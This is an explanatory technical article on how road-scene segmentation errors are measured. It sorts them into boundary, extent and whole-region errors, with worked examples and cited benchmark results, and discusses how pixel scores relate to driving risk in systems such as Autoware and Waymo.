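# Boundary errors in road-scene segmentation, and what pixel scores miss about driving risk

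## How a vehicle gets from labelled pixels to a drivable area

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, pavement or pedestrian, to every pixel of a camera image. It can also assign a class to every point in the cloud produced by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems use these labels to locate the road surface and its edges, and to distinguish things a car may drive over from things it must not touch. Neural networks have done most of this segmentation since the mid-2010s.

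Researchers usually score a segmentation network by comparing its labels, pixel by pixel, with labels that people have drawn on the same images. The more pixels agree, the higher the score. The vehicle, however, follows a path over the ground. If a thin strip of pixels along a kerb is wrong, the planning software can place the kerb a few decimetres from its true position, which makes the path dangerous. The path is also dangerous if a whole region carries the wrong class and a person is missing from the scene as a result. Judging how well a pixel score reflects the safety of a path requires knowing how the labels are produced and how the vehicle uses them.

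### From class scores to one label per pixel

A segmentation network takes the colour values of an image and outputs a list of numbers for each pixel, with one number per class. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, write the network as a function that returns this list as a vector (v₁, …, vₙ). The pixel's label is the class with the largest number, and selecting that class is called argmax.

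Most networks first pass the raw scores z through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A pixel with raw scores of 2 for road, 1 for pavement and −1 for pedestrian, for example, has softmax probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035, and argmax picks road. A pixel right beside the kerb might have scores of 1.1, 1 and −1, which give probabilities of about 0.49, 0.45 and 0.06. Road and pavement are nearly tied, but argmax still picks road, so the two pixels look identical in the finished label image.

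Softmax values resemble probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that 70% of pixels with a value of 0.7 are labelled correctly. This match between predicted confidence and actual accuracy is called calibration, and engineers have to check it separately.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as blur, distance, or an edge where grass has grown over the kerb and two careful people would draw the line differently. More training images of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as an overturned trailer or a road surface absent from its training images. Training on images that include such cases can reduce it. Without them, softmax may still give one class a high value for an unfamiliar object, so a high value does not prove that the training images included anything similar.

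### Pixel accuracy, IoU and mIoU on a small grid

Here is a scene of 24 pixels, with R for road, P for pavement and X for a pedestrian standing on the road. The correct labels are on the left and a network's output is on the right.

```
Truth            Prediction
R R R R P P      R R R R P P
R X R R P P      R R R R P P
R X R R P P      R R R R P P
R R R R P P      R R R R R P
```

The network has missed the pedestrian (two pixels) and put one pavement pixel on the wrong side of the kerb. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, is 21 of 24, or 87.5%.

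Intersection over union (IoU) measures one class at a time. It is the number of pixels labelled as that class in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number labelled as that class in at least one of them. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), that is TP / (TP + FP + FN).

| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 14 | 3 | 0 | 14/17 = 82.4% |
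| Pavement | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0/2 = 0% |

The mean IoU over the classes (mIoU) is 56.6%, far below the pixel accuracy, because each class counts equally however few pixels it has. On a grid this small, missing one pedestrian can reduce a class's IoU to zero. Benchmarks usually add up the counts over all test images before dividing, so missing one pedestrian among thousands barely changes the mIoU.

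Some papers use "pixel accuracy" to mean the recall of one class, which is the share of that class's true pixels that the network labelled correctly. Recall for the road in the grid is 14 of 14, even though the network also labelled a person and a piece of pavement as road. Below, pixel accuracy always means the share of all pixels that the network labelled correctly.

### From the image to a path

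A planner works in metres, so the labels have to move from the image onto the ground. *Deep Semantic Lane Segmentation for Mapless Driving* (Meyer, Salscheider and colleagues, 2018) presented a complete pipeline for this. Its network gave each pixel a class, such as "ego lane" for the lane the vehicle is driving in, and kept the softmax value, which the paper calls a "pseudo-probability". A second camera beside the first supplied depth, because the shift of a point between the two images gives its distance. Every labelled pixel thus became a labelled point in space. The pipeline dropped all points more than half a metre above the ground and projected the rest straight down onto a 100 by 100 metre grid of 10-centimetre cells. The result is a bird's-eye view, a map that shows the scene from above and in metres.

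Close to the vehicle, many pixels land in the same cell, and their labels may differ. The cell takes the label with the largest sum of softmax values. For example, two opposite-lane pixels at 0.9 each sum to 1.8, which exceeds the 1.5 from three ego-lane pixels at 0.5 each. Far from the vehicle, few pixels land in the grid and many cells stay empty. Meyer and colleagues filled these gaps by adding up about ten successive frames, aligned using the vehicle's own motion. They took cars and pedestrians from the current frame only, so that a car's old position would not cover road that had since become free. Mean IoU over the lane classes was 64.1% in this accumulated view, compared with 58.3% in the camera image. Ego-lane IoU was 80.0% in both.

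The last step is to turn the grid into a drivable area, the region in which the planner may place a path. To find this corridor, Meyer and colleagues divided the ground ahead into strips across the direction of travel. In each strip, they started from the centre of the corridor in the previous strip and moved the left and right borders outwards until the label changed. The borders therefore follow the labels exactly, including any errors. If the network places the edge of the lane two cells too far out, the corridor is 20 centimetres too wide on that side. If it labels a pedestrian as ego lane, the corridor includes the spot where the pedestrian stands.

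More recent networks learn to produce the bird's-eye view themselves. *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2024) recounts that early versions segmented this view cell by cell, while later ones output road edges and lane lines as chains of points. The result is an online map, which the vehicle draws from its sensors while driving.

Vehicles rarely rely on cameras alone. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), LiDAR gives the company's robotaxis the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras supply meaning, such as the text of signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. The robotaxis also use a detailed map made in advance.

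Combining sensors can spread a segmentation error as well as correct it. Autoware, an open-source platform for automated driving, includes a filter that lays LiDAR points over the segmented camera image. According to Autoware's *segmentation_pointcloud_fusion* page, points that fall on road, pavement, buildings or sky count as less important, and the software can remove them. If a developer sets the filter to drop road points and the camera network labels a pedestrian as road, the filter also removes the LiDAR points that hit the pedestrian from the data it passes on. Other detectors that use the unfiltered points may still find the person.

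The drivable area often comes from a source other than segmentation. Autoware's default planner reads it from a prepared map, using the left border of the leftmost usable lane and the right border of the rightmost one. The planner calculates the final path between these borders, and Autoware's *Planning component design* provides for a stop before the vehicle would leave the area. In such a design, a blurred kerb in the camera image does not move the edge of the drivable area, but an outdated map would misplace it. An error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position would shift the vehicle relative to that edge.

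Planners also keep a safety margin between the vehicle and any edge or obstacle. In a tuning guide for a small vehicle, Autoware lowers the preferred sideways gap to other cars from 0.5 to 0.3 metres. A 20-centimetre error in the position of a parked car's side uses up 40% of the larger gap and two thirds of the smaller one. Cheng and colleagues argue that wrong pixels along an object's border may have no effect on safety, provided that the planner's buffer is large enough to cover them. The buffer is not always that large. Autoware's *Boundary Departure Checker*, a module that tests planned paths against the road borders in the map, enlarges the vehicle's outline to allow for errors in its estimated position, but the module's default sideways threshold is one centimetre. A developer who replaced the map's borders with borders from a camera would need a much larger threshold.

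### What current driving systems use segmentation for

Carmakers and suppliers differ in how much of the pipeline above they keep. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) describes three options: modular pipelines, pure end-to-end learning (one network turns sensor data into driving commands), and a structured approach between the two.

Segmentation is still a separate module in driver assistance. In Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025), Shimon Solodkin, a product director at the supplier Mobileye, lists a "pixel segmentation DNN" (a deep neural network) among the software on the company's EyeQ6L chip. Autoware offers a LiDAR counterpart as an option. According to its *Perception component reference implementation design*, version 2.0.0 removes the ground from the point cloud with a simpler filter by default, but users can switch on PTv3, a network that labels every point and also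 takes over ground removal. Autoware recommends this labelling for objects that its other detectors handle poorly, especially vegetation and traffic cones.

At Waymo, the labels are one output of a much larger network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data and produces objects, "semantics" and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry information to other parts of the network. A decoder turns all of these into maps, forecasts of other road users' behaviour, and paths for the vehicle. Waymo does not say whether the semantics are labels for single pixels. Because the decoder also uses the embeddings, a label's accuracy does not by itself determine whether the path is good. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

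Other companies combine the approaches differently. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) blends end-to-end learning with dedicated models for sensing, planning and acting, and NVIDIA runs a safety-certified perception and planning system alongside an end-to-end one. Tesla went further and replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

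In end-to-end systems, road edges and segmented maps may serve mainly to train the network or to show people what it has detected. Gu and colleagues cite research networks such as UniAD, where mapping is an extra training task and also feeds the later stages. In comma's driver-assistance software, openpilot, the model predicts lane lines and road edges only for visualization, and the part that drives does not use them, according to the 2026 release notes for *openpilot 0.11*. A half-metre error in a predicted road edge would therefore affect the display but not the steering.

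Segmentation can also act as a check on an end-to-end driving system. *Vision Pilot*, Autoware's system for motorway driving with a single front camera, steers and brakes with end-to-end networks and adds perception networks as "safety guardrails". Autoware's *Software Configuration* page lists one network for the drivable road surface, another for lanes and road edges, and a third, *SceneSeg*, for obstacles of any type. SceneSeg is trained to label foreground objects, background and drivable road, but the vehicle uses only the foreground labels when it drives. On the validation images, SceneSeg's mIoU is 90.7% overall but 58.2% for foreground objects, and only the foreground score bears on whether the car brakes for a loose tyre.

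## Boundary errors, extent errors and whole-region errors

In the 24-pixel scene above, IoU for the road class counts both the missed pedestrian and the misplaced kerb pixel as false positives. In *What's Outside the Intersection?*, presented at the 2024 WACV computer-vision conference, Bernhard, Amoroso and colleagues proposed sorting wrong pixels by how they relate to what the network got right. A boundary error is a wrong pixel close to a class boundary that the network found but placed inexactly. An extent error belongs to a region that the network found but made much too large or too small. A whole-region error, which the paper calls a "segment error", belongs to a connected region that the network got entirely wrong.

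### How the sorting works

The method needs only the true and predicted labels and, like IoU, treats each class separately. It sorts the class's false positives and false negatives. It also uses the true negatives, which for the road class are the pixels marked as road in neither the true nor the predicted labels.

In the boundary test, a wrong pixel becomes a candidate boundary error if both a true positive and a true negative lie within d pixels of it, which means the network has found a transition between road and something else nearby. Bernhard and colleagues then add neighbouring errors of the same type (false positives to false positives, false negatives to false negatives) within d pixels of a candidate, so a boundary error can lie up to 2d pixels from correctly labelled pixels. They also remove any connected patch of candidates that does not directly touch both a true positive and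 a true negative, because such a patch does not sit on a transition.

An overlap test sorts the remaining wrong pixels into extent errors and whole-region errors. A false positive lies in a connected region that the network labelled as road. If any part of that region really is road, the pixel is an extent error, and otherwise it is a whole-region error. A false negative lies in a connected region of true road, and it is an extent error if the network labelled any part of that region as road. Bernhard and colleagues prove that every wrong pixel falls into exactly one category.

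Dividing each category's pixel count by TP + FP + FN, the denominator of IoU, gives three error shares that account for everything IoU leaves out:

IoU + boundary share + extent share + whole-region share = 100%

For the small scene, with d set to one pixel, the shares are:

| Class | IoU | Boundary | Extent | Whole-region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 82.4% | 5.9% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Pavement | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
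| Pedestrian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mean | 56.6% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 33.3% |

The missed pedestrian appears in two rows. Its two pixels are a whole-region error in the pedestrian class and an extent error in the road class, because the network detected the road but also labelled the pedestrian as road. A larger d would not turn the extent error into a boundary error, since correctly labelled road surrounds the pedestrian and no true negative touches it.

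The choice of d matters for errors along an edge, because a smaller d moves errors from the boundary category to the extent category. Bernhard and colleagues advise choosing d so that a deviation of 2d still counts as close for the application. On Cityscapes, a dataset of city street scenes, they set d to 0.25% of the image diagonal, which is about 6 pixels in a 2048 by 1024 image.

### Where networks lose their points

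Bernhard and colleagues ran PSPNet, a 2017 network, on several datasets. They used a different network for the retinal images in the last row.

| Dataset | mIoU | Lost to boundary errors | Lost to extent errors | Lost to whole-region errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes, 19 classes) | 79.6 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| ADE20K (everyday scenes, 150 classes) | 42.5 | 9.3 | 17.4 | 30.8 |
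| iSAID (aerial images) | 65.4 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| STARE (blood vessels in the retina) | 84.0 | 15.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On street scenes, boundary errors lower the score more than the other two types do. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes that a model can confuse, whole-region errors lower it more than three times as much as boundary errors do. The boundary figures for the two datasets are not strictly comparable, because d was set differently on ADE20K, at 1% of the diagonal.

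The 8.4 points are an average over 19 classes, so they are not a direct measure of badly placed kerbs. *Diagnostics in Semantic Segmentation* (Nekrasov, Shen and Reid, 2018) lists the Cityscapes scores of a network called ResNet-38 by class, with an IoU of 97.9% for road and 62.4% for poles. Thin and rare classes therefore pull the mean down far more than the road does.

Two networks with nearly the same mIoU can make different kinds of errors. Older designs assign a class to each pixel, while newer ones such as Mask2Former and OneFormer predict whole masks and assign a class to each mask. On ADE20K, Mask2Former with a large backbone reached an mIoU of 56.0, and UPerNet, a pixel-by-pixel design, reached 56.3. Mask2Former lost fewer points to boundary errors (7.2 against 8.4) and extent errors (8.2 against 11.7), but more to whole-region errors (28.5 against 23.6), in which an entire region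 gets the wrong class.

A network that finds more objects also has more outlines to get wrong, which complicates this comparison. Bernhard and colleagues therefore also divide the boundary errors by the sum of the true positives and the boundary errors. Mask2Former still does better on this measure, at 12.7% against 14.5%.

They then combined the two kinds of network. UPerNet predicted which classes were present in an image, and OneFormer produced masks for those classes only. The best pairing raised OneFormer's mIoU slightly, from 58.0 to 58.6, without any new training.

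Some changes improve the mIoU while making whole-region errors worse. One common technique is to run a network on flipped and rescaled copies of an image and average the results. For DeepLabV3+, another pixel-by-pixel network, Bernhard and colleagues found that averaging raised mIoU from 45.5 to 46.0 and cut boundary errors from 9.0 to 7.9 points, but the loss from regions that the network missed completely rose from 15.5 to 18.1 points. Part of that rise comes from the overlap test, which counts a region as an extent error rather than a miss if even one of its pixels is correct. Averaging tends to erase these small groups of correct pixels. A few correct pixels on a pedestrian are useful to a vehicle only if its planner would react to them.

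Training PSPNet four times as long on a dataset of 171 classes reduced its whole-region errors from 39.0 to 37.8 points and its extent errors from 16.3 to 15.6, but its boundary errors stayed at about 6.

These models all date from 2023 or earlier. More recent measurements divide the errors differently but also show many of them at edges. *Semantic Prism* (2026) reports pixel accuracy on Cityscapes for a network built on an image generator. Accuracy was 73.8% within three pixels of a true class boundary, 97.9% elsewhere and 95.1% overall, so the band along the boundaries holds about 12% of the pixels and about 62% of the wrong ones. Not all of those are boundary errors in the sense of Bernhard and colleagues, because the band also includes most of any thin or tiny object that the network missed. *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar mixture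 in its sample images. The predictions preserve most of the street's broad layout, and the remaining errors include inexact boundaries and missed small objects.

*Multiclass Boundary Refinement with Neural Cellular Automata* (Meira, Giraldi and dos Santos, 2026) separates "position errors" from "semantic errors" in aerial images of Poland. The paper's starting network scored 83.7% on mIoU but only 46.6% on Boundary IoU. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues introduced the latter score, which counts only pixels near a contour, in *Boundary IoU* (2021). Meira and colleagues then trained a small add-on to shift the contours, which raised the boundary score by 2.4 points, while the score for the interiors of regions fell by 0.2. A correction applied to every pixel can introduce stray mistakes inside regions that were already right.

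### Five road scenes

Suppose a front camera delivers images of Cityscapes size, so that d is 6 pixels. Here is how the scheme sorts five errors:

| Error | In the road class | In the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb drawn 10 pixels too far out | Boundary | Boundary (pavement) |
| Whole pavement labelled as road | Extent | Whole-region (pavement) |
| Box on the road labelled as road | Extent | Whole-region (obstacle) |
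| Pole beside the road drawn half its width to one side | None | Boundary (pole) |
| Wet concrete labelled as road | Extent, or no error at all | Whole-region, if such a class exists |

The misplaced kerb leaves a 10-pixel-wide strip of pavement labelled as road. Only the two middle pixels of its width lie within 6 pixels of both correct road and correct pavement, but the rest lie within 6 pixels of those two, so the whole strip counts as a boundary error. An 11-pixel strip is still entirely a boundary error. At 12 pixels, no pixel is within 6 pixels of both correct road and correct pavement, so the entire strip becomes an extent error. The danger, however, grows gradually with the strip's width on the ground, which also depends on how far away the kerb is.

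*When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing* (2024) further divides boundary errors into false responses (often due to texture or noise), merging mistakes (typical of low contrast) and displacements. A kerb drawn 10 pixels too far out is a displacement. If a grey kerb blends into grey asphalt and the network labels them as one surface, the error is closer to a merging mistake.

When a network labels a whole pavement as road, the road class has an extent error, because the false road connects to real road. The pavement class has a whole-region error. If the network had labelled any pixel of that pavement correctly, the pavement class would have an extent error too.

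Models also often confuse road and roadside surfaces in LiDAR scans. In *BhopalMLS* (2026), a dataset from dense Indian streets, four large pretrained models labelled 37–51% of the "ground" points as road, even after fine-tuning on the dataset. The paper attributes such errors to confusion at boundaries between adjacent structures. Its percentages do not show where the wrong points lie, but a model that mislabels this much of a class has probably labelled whole strips of verge as road as well as misplacing edges.

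The shape of an error can matter more than the number of wrong points. *InterLoc* (2025) tested a method for locating road junctions from LiDAR scans by deleting 20% of the road points at random and relabelling as road 20% of the points on pavements, parking areas and other ground. The error in the position of the junction's centre grew by less than a metre at the median. These wrong points were scattered, whereas the same number in one solid strip along a kerb would have moved the edge of the road.

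The missed box is like the missed pedestrian if the dataset has a class for it. Cityscapes has no class for loose cargo. Annotators can mark such an object as "void", which excludes its pixels from scoring, so a network can label the box as road without lowering any score.

Thin objects are almost all boundary. On the retinal vessels, boundary errors accounted for 15.4 of the 16 points that the network lost. If a pole is 6 pixels wide and the network places it 3 pixels too far to the left, half of the predicted pole overlaps the true one. IoU is then 3/9, or 33%, and the whole loss counts as boundary error. If the network places it 6 pixels too far to the left, nothing overlaps, and the true pole and the predicted one both become whole-region errors. The same shift on a lorry would be a minor boundary error. If the network detects only the upper half of the pole, most of the missing part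 is an extent error.

The network may trace the outline of the wet concrete perfectly, and whether labelling it as road is an error then depends on the list of classes. If the annotators count every paved surface as road, it is not an error, even though no car should drive onto fresh concrete. The labels can also cause a high error rate. Bernhard and colleagues noticed that PSPNet had an extremely high whole-region error rate for the class "fog". When they inspected the dataset, they found that its labels did not clearly distinguish fog from clouds.

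Extent errors cover the widest range of cases, from a lorry with its rear end missing to a box labelled as road. They can also include a missed person, because the scheme works with connected regions rather than individual objects. Two pedestrians who overlap in the image form a single region. If the network finds one and misses the other, most of the missed person counts as an extent error. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has the reverse effect. A lamp post in front of a parked car splits the car into two regions, and missing the smaller one counts as a whole-region error.

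### The older split between mislocalisation and confusion

Nekrasov and colleagues used a simpler rule in 2018. They called a wrong pixel mislocalised if the network's label for it occurs in the ground truth somewhere within a square patch around that pixel. They classed all other errors as confusion with a similar class, a dissimilar class or the background. On Cityscapes, the patches extended 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. According to the paper, correcting the mislocalised pixels would raise the scores of the classes shown by about 5 to more than 20 points, even with the smallest patch. The road cannot gain that much, because its IoU in their tests was already close to 98%.

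Their test does not check whether the network found the object. Suppose the network labels a box 20 pixels wide as road. Every pixel of the box lies within 10 pixels of real road, so the whole box counts as mislocalised, just as a blurred kerb would. The scheme of Bernhard and colleagues classifies the miss as a whole-region error of the obstacle class, which is a better description for anyone concerned with safety.

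Treating similar classes as one also causes problems for driving. Nekrasov and colleagues, who followed the Cityscapes hierarchy in grouping road and pavement as "flat", suggest that some applications could merge similar classes. Merging road and pavement would remove the distinction a car needs to stay off the pavement.

Both networks they tested also did worst on small objects and on very long or tall ones. On eight images with small cars from a general photo dataset, enlarging the relevant part of the image fourfold before the network processed it raised overall accuracy on the cars from 41% to 75%. Some whole-region errors therefore occur because the object covers too few pixels, not because it is unfamiliar.

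### Counting obstacles instead of pixels

Obstacles fill 0.12% of the pixels in both Lost and Found, a set of German street scenes with obstacles on the road, and the obstacle images of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. For *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) collected 327 images with 388 obstacles, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. They score only the road area, where a network that labelled every pixel as road would reach a pixel accuracy of 99.7% and miss every obstacle.

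Chan and colleagues therefore also score each connected obstacle as a unit, whatever its size. For a true obstacle k, they collect all predicted obstacle regions that touch it, which together form K, and compute an adjusted IoU:

sIoU = |k ∩ K| / |(k ∪ K) \ A|

Here A is the set of pixels belonging to all other true obstacles. Excluding them avoids penalising a prediction that joins two neighbouring boxes into one region, since the vehicle has to avoid both anyway. An obstacle counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if the share of it that covers true obstacles is at or below the same threshold. Chan and colleagues combine the counts into an F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP), and average it over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

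These are results for three of the methods they tested, with misses and false alarms at a threshold of 0.25:

| Method | F1 over pixels | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False alarms | F1 over obstacles (averaged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 79.6 | 136 | 151 | 54.2 |
| SynBoost | 70.1 | 133 | 352 | 40.4 |
| Road inpainting | 67.5 | 79 | 580 | 40.2 |

The method with the best pixel score missed more than a third of the obstacles. Road inpainting, which repaints patches of road and looks for differences from the real image, had the lowest pixel score of the three methods but missed the fewest obstacles. However, it produced almost four times as many false alarms as maximized entropy, and a car that brakes for every false alarm is also unsafe.

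Boundary errors still affect per-object scores. If a network finds an obstacle of 10 by 10 pixels but draws it one pixel too large on every side, the overlap is 100/144, or 0.69, so the obstacle counts as missed at a threshold of 0.75. Some of the misses at strict thresholds are therefore obstacles that a car could easily have avoided.

Later work on road obstacles has kept these scores. *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (2022) points out that pixel scores give more weight to near and large obstacles than to distant and small ones, because they take up more of the image. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) uses the per-object scores as its main comparison because some popular pixel scores avoid fixing a threshold, which a vehicle has to do before it can act. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and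 colleagues, 2026) extends the testing to video, with 11 existing methods on four benchmarks. Besides counting obstacles, it measures how consistent the labels remain from frame to frame. It includes the background in that measure because scoring the obstacle class alone would favour methods with many false alarms.

Researchers in medical imaging face the same problem. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) describes errors along a contour as numerous, easy to see and often of little consequence. Missed parts of a lesion are fewer, but a reviewer who follows the predicted contour will not see them. A system meant to catch a given share of all wrong pixels can reach that target mostly by catching contour errors.

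### Which error is more dangerous

A large enough safety margin can compensate for a boundary error, but a planner leaves no margin around an object missing from its map. A whole-region error is therefore usually more dangerous when the object is in the vehicle's path, unless LiDAR, radar or a separate detector picks it up.

A whole-region error may not matter if it is away from the vehicle's path or confuses two classes that the vehicle must avoid anyway. The models in *BhopalMLS* labelled 47–65% of fence points as building and a smaller share of ground points as road. A car must avoid both fences and buildings, but labelling ground as road adds space that the planner may use.

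The effect of an extent error depends on its direction. If the network labels a pavement as road, the corridor found by the search of Meyer and colleagues widens by the pavement's full width, which is more than a normal margin can cover. If the network cuts off part of the road, the car has less room and may stop unnecessarily. Detecting half of a lorry straight ahead can be enough to trigger braking, but it is not enough for planning a path close beside the missing half.

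Boundary errors are more dangerous than whole-region errors where the margin is small and crossing the edge would be dangerous, as on a narrow road beside a drop or a wall. Missing a bench on the far pavement is a whole-region error, but it is harmless by comparison. An edge that the network always draws too far out is also worse than one that jitters from frame to frame, because jitter partly averages out. Vehicles drive beside road edges nearly all the time and only rarely meet a box in their lane, so a small risk per kilometre of kerb can add up.

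## Why networks and human labels are least exact at class boundaries

Segmentation errors concentrate near class boundaries, even in networks of quite different design. In *SegFix*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2020) plotted the errors of three networks on Cityscapes by distance from the nearest boundary. Many were within about five pixels of it, and there were fewer farther inside the regions. These errors come partly from the camera and the network, and partly from the hand-drawn labels used to train and score the network.

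### Blended pixels and coarse grids

A camera pixel records the light from a small patch of the scene. If 60% of the patch is asphalt with a brightness of 80 and 40% is kerb with a brightness of 180, the pixel records 120, which matches neither surface. The pixel still gets only one class label. Lens blur, motion and image processing widen the strip of blended pixels at the boundary. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) lists debayering, which fills in a pixel's missing colours from its neighbours, and rectification, which resamples the image to align the views from the two cameras.

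Class boundaries are also uncertain in LiDAR data. *Uncertainty-Aware Scene Understanding via Efficient Sampling-Free Confidence Estimation* (Shojaei Miandashti, Zou and Brenner, 2024) lists measurement noise and the change in point density with distance among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty. If neighbouring points on the ground are 30 centimetres apart, a kerb between them could be anywhere in the gap.

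Most networks shrink the image to reduce computation and to use more of the scene in each prediction. A network with a stride of 8 produces one set of class scores for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, so a 2048 by 1024 image becomes a grid of 256 by 128 blocks. If each block received a single label, a vertical edge would shift to the nearest block border, up to 4 pixels away and 2 on average.

Cordts and colleagues measured the cost of such a grid without any network. They gave each block of the true labels its most common class, enlarged the result to full size and scored it as if it were a prediction:

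| Block width in pixels | Road IoU | Pavement IoU | Person IoU | Pole IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 96.5 | 90.4 | 97.2 |
| 8 | 98.6 | 93.4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 90.7 |
| 16 | 97.8 | 88.8 | 81.0 | 50.9 | 84.6 |
| 32 | 96.0 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 30.9 | 75.4 |

With 8-pixel blocks, the score for poles falls by almost a third, while the score for the road falls by 1.4 points, even though the same grid displaces the road's edges too.

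Real networks do somewhat better because they enlarge the score map before picking labels. Suppose the road score is 3 higher than the pavement score at the centre of one block and 1 lower at the centre of the next. Linear interpolation makes the two scores equal three quarters of the way between the centres, 6 pixels from the first. The edge can therefore fall between block centres if the network has learned to encode its position in the scores. Detail narrower than a block is harder to recover. When Cordts and colleagues reduced the stride of an early network from 32 to 8, pole IoU rose from 35.2% to 47.4%, and road IoU from 97.1% to 97.4%.

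Large pretrained backbones, which turn the image into features for a smaller decoder to label, have brought the coarse grid back. Many are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches typically 16 pixels wide. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced one such family of backbones, calls this a fundamental problem for a task that needs an accurate prediction for every pixel.

### What the training loss rewards

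Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. The loss for each pixel is −ln(p), where p is the softmax value of the labelled class, and every pixel has equal weight in the average. If a network places a 1,000-pixel-long kerb 3 pixels too far out in an image of about 2.1 million pixels, the error covers 3,000 pixels, or 0.14% of the terms in the average.

Each of those terms also tends to be small. The pixel beside the kerb in the first section had values of 0.49 for road and 0.45 for pavement. If the true class is pavement, its loss is 0.80. Swapping the two values would correct the prediction but lower the loss only to 0.71. A pedestrian pixel with a pedestrian value of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training can therefore reduce the loss far more by fixing confident mistakes than by correcting near-ties at an edge.

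Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin (2024), in *Sfumato Supervision*, measured this dilution in networks that outline individual objects. They damaged the outlines of some training masks and tested whether a high loss identified the damaged ones. The loss over the whole mask ranked a damaged mask above a clean one 53–60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The loss in a narrow band along the outline did so 72–76% of the time.

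### How people draw the labels

Cityscapes annotators outlined distant objects first, using polygons with rough edges where something hid the object, and then drew nearer objects on top. The two regions share one line, so a misplaced line is wrong for both classes. Gaps through which the background shows count as part of the object. Kerbs count as pavement, so the boundary is at the kerb's road side. Each image took more than an hour and a half to label. For a further 20,000 images, annotators spent less than seven minutes on each, working faster and drawing the boundaries less accurately.

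Two annotators independently labelled 30 of the carefully drawn images. They agreed on 96% of the pixels, or on 98% after Cordts and colleagues excluded pixels that either annotator had marked as void. Agreement was this high mostly because the interiors of roads and buildings are easy to label. In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) compared 30 doubly labelled Cityscapes images region by region. Where two annotators' regions overlapped enough to match, their average IoU was 84.2%. A gap of 2 pixels all round gives about that value for a square object 50 pixels wide (46²/50² = 84.6%), as does a gap of 8 pixels for one 200 pixels wide. The annotators also disagreed about which regions were there, with an F1 score of 82.1%.

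Agreement is lower in other datasets. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016), one annotator relabelled images after a break and gave 82.4% of the pixels the same label. The most common difference was in how well the outlines fitted. In *BhopalMLS*, two passes over the same streets agreed on 93.4% of LiDAR points with 12 classes and 76.8% with 62 classes. The comparison excludes points near boundaries, where agreement is probably lowest.

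Leaving out a band along every boundary can also make a network look more accurate than it is. For the network in *Semantic Prism*, ignoring everything within three pixels of a boundary would exclude most of its wrong pixels from the score. Void labels hide errors too. Because labels far from the camera are imprecise, *PanopticNeRF-360* (2023) sets labelled areas of fewer than 100 pixels to void, which can include a distant pedestrian. An audit in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) found parts of roads and pavements in Cityscapes that annotators had mistakenly left unlabelled.

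Annotators are also poor judges of where their labels are unreliable. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's reported confidence did not match their performance. If annotators apply the void label only where they feel unsure, they will miss some of the doubtful pixels.

### What inexact outlines do to a trained network

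Errors in the outlines of training labels harm a network more than the same amount of error scattered across pixels. Heller, Dean and Papanikolopoulos (2018), in *Imperfect Segmentation Labels*, trained networks to find the liver in medical scans and scored them with Dice, which is the F1 score over pixels. A network called U-Net scored 0.913 with the original labels. When they randomly moved points on the training outlines in and out until the labels matched the originals with a Dice of only 0.85, U-Net's score fell to 0.752. When they flipped scattered pixels to introduce the same amount of error, it scored 0.918. A flipped pixel differs from its neighbours, whereas moving an outline changes a whole stretch of pixels together.

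Boundary errors in training labels also do more harm when they all go in the same direction. Kimhi and colleagues trained models on everyday photos and measured Boundary AP, a 0–100 score for finding objects that emphasises how well their outlines fit. Shrinking every training mask cut the score from 17.1 to 8.6, and enlarging every mask did the same. Choosing at random between shrinking and enlarging lowered it only to 15.3, because much of the error averaged out. A rule that made all annotators draw kerbs slightly too far out would therefore do more harm than random drawing errors.

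On computer-generated driving scenes, the most severe mixture of label errors tested lowered Boundary AP by 39%, from 15.9 to 9.8, while the ordinary mask score fell by 27%. The mixture included wrong categories and missing objects, so inaccurate outlines caused only part of these drops.

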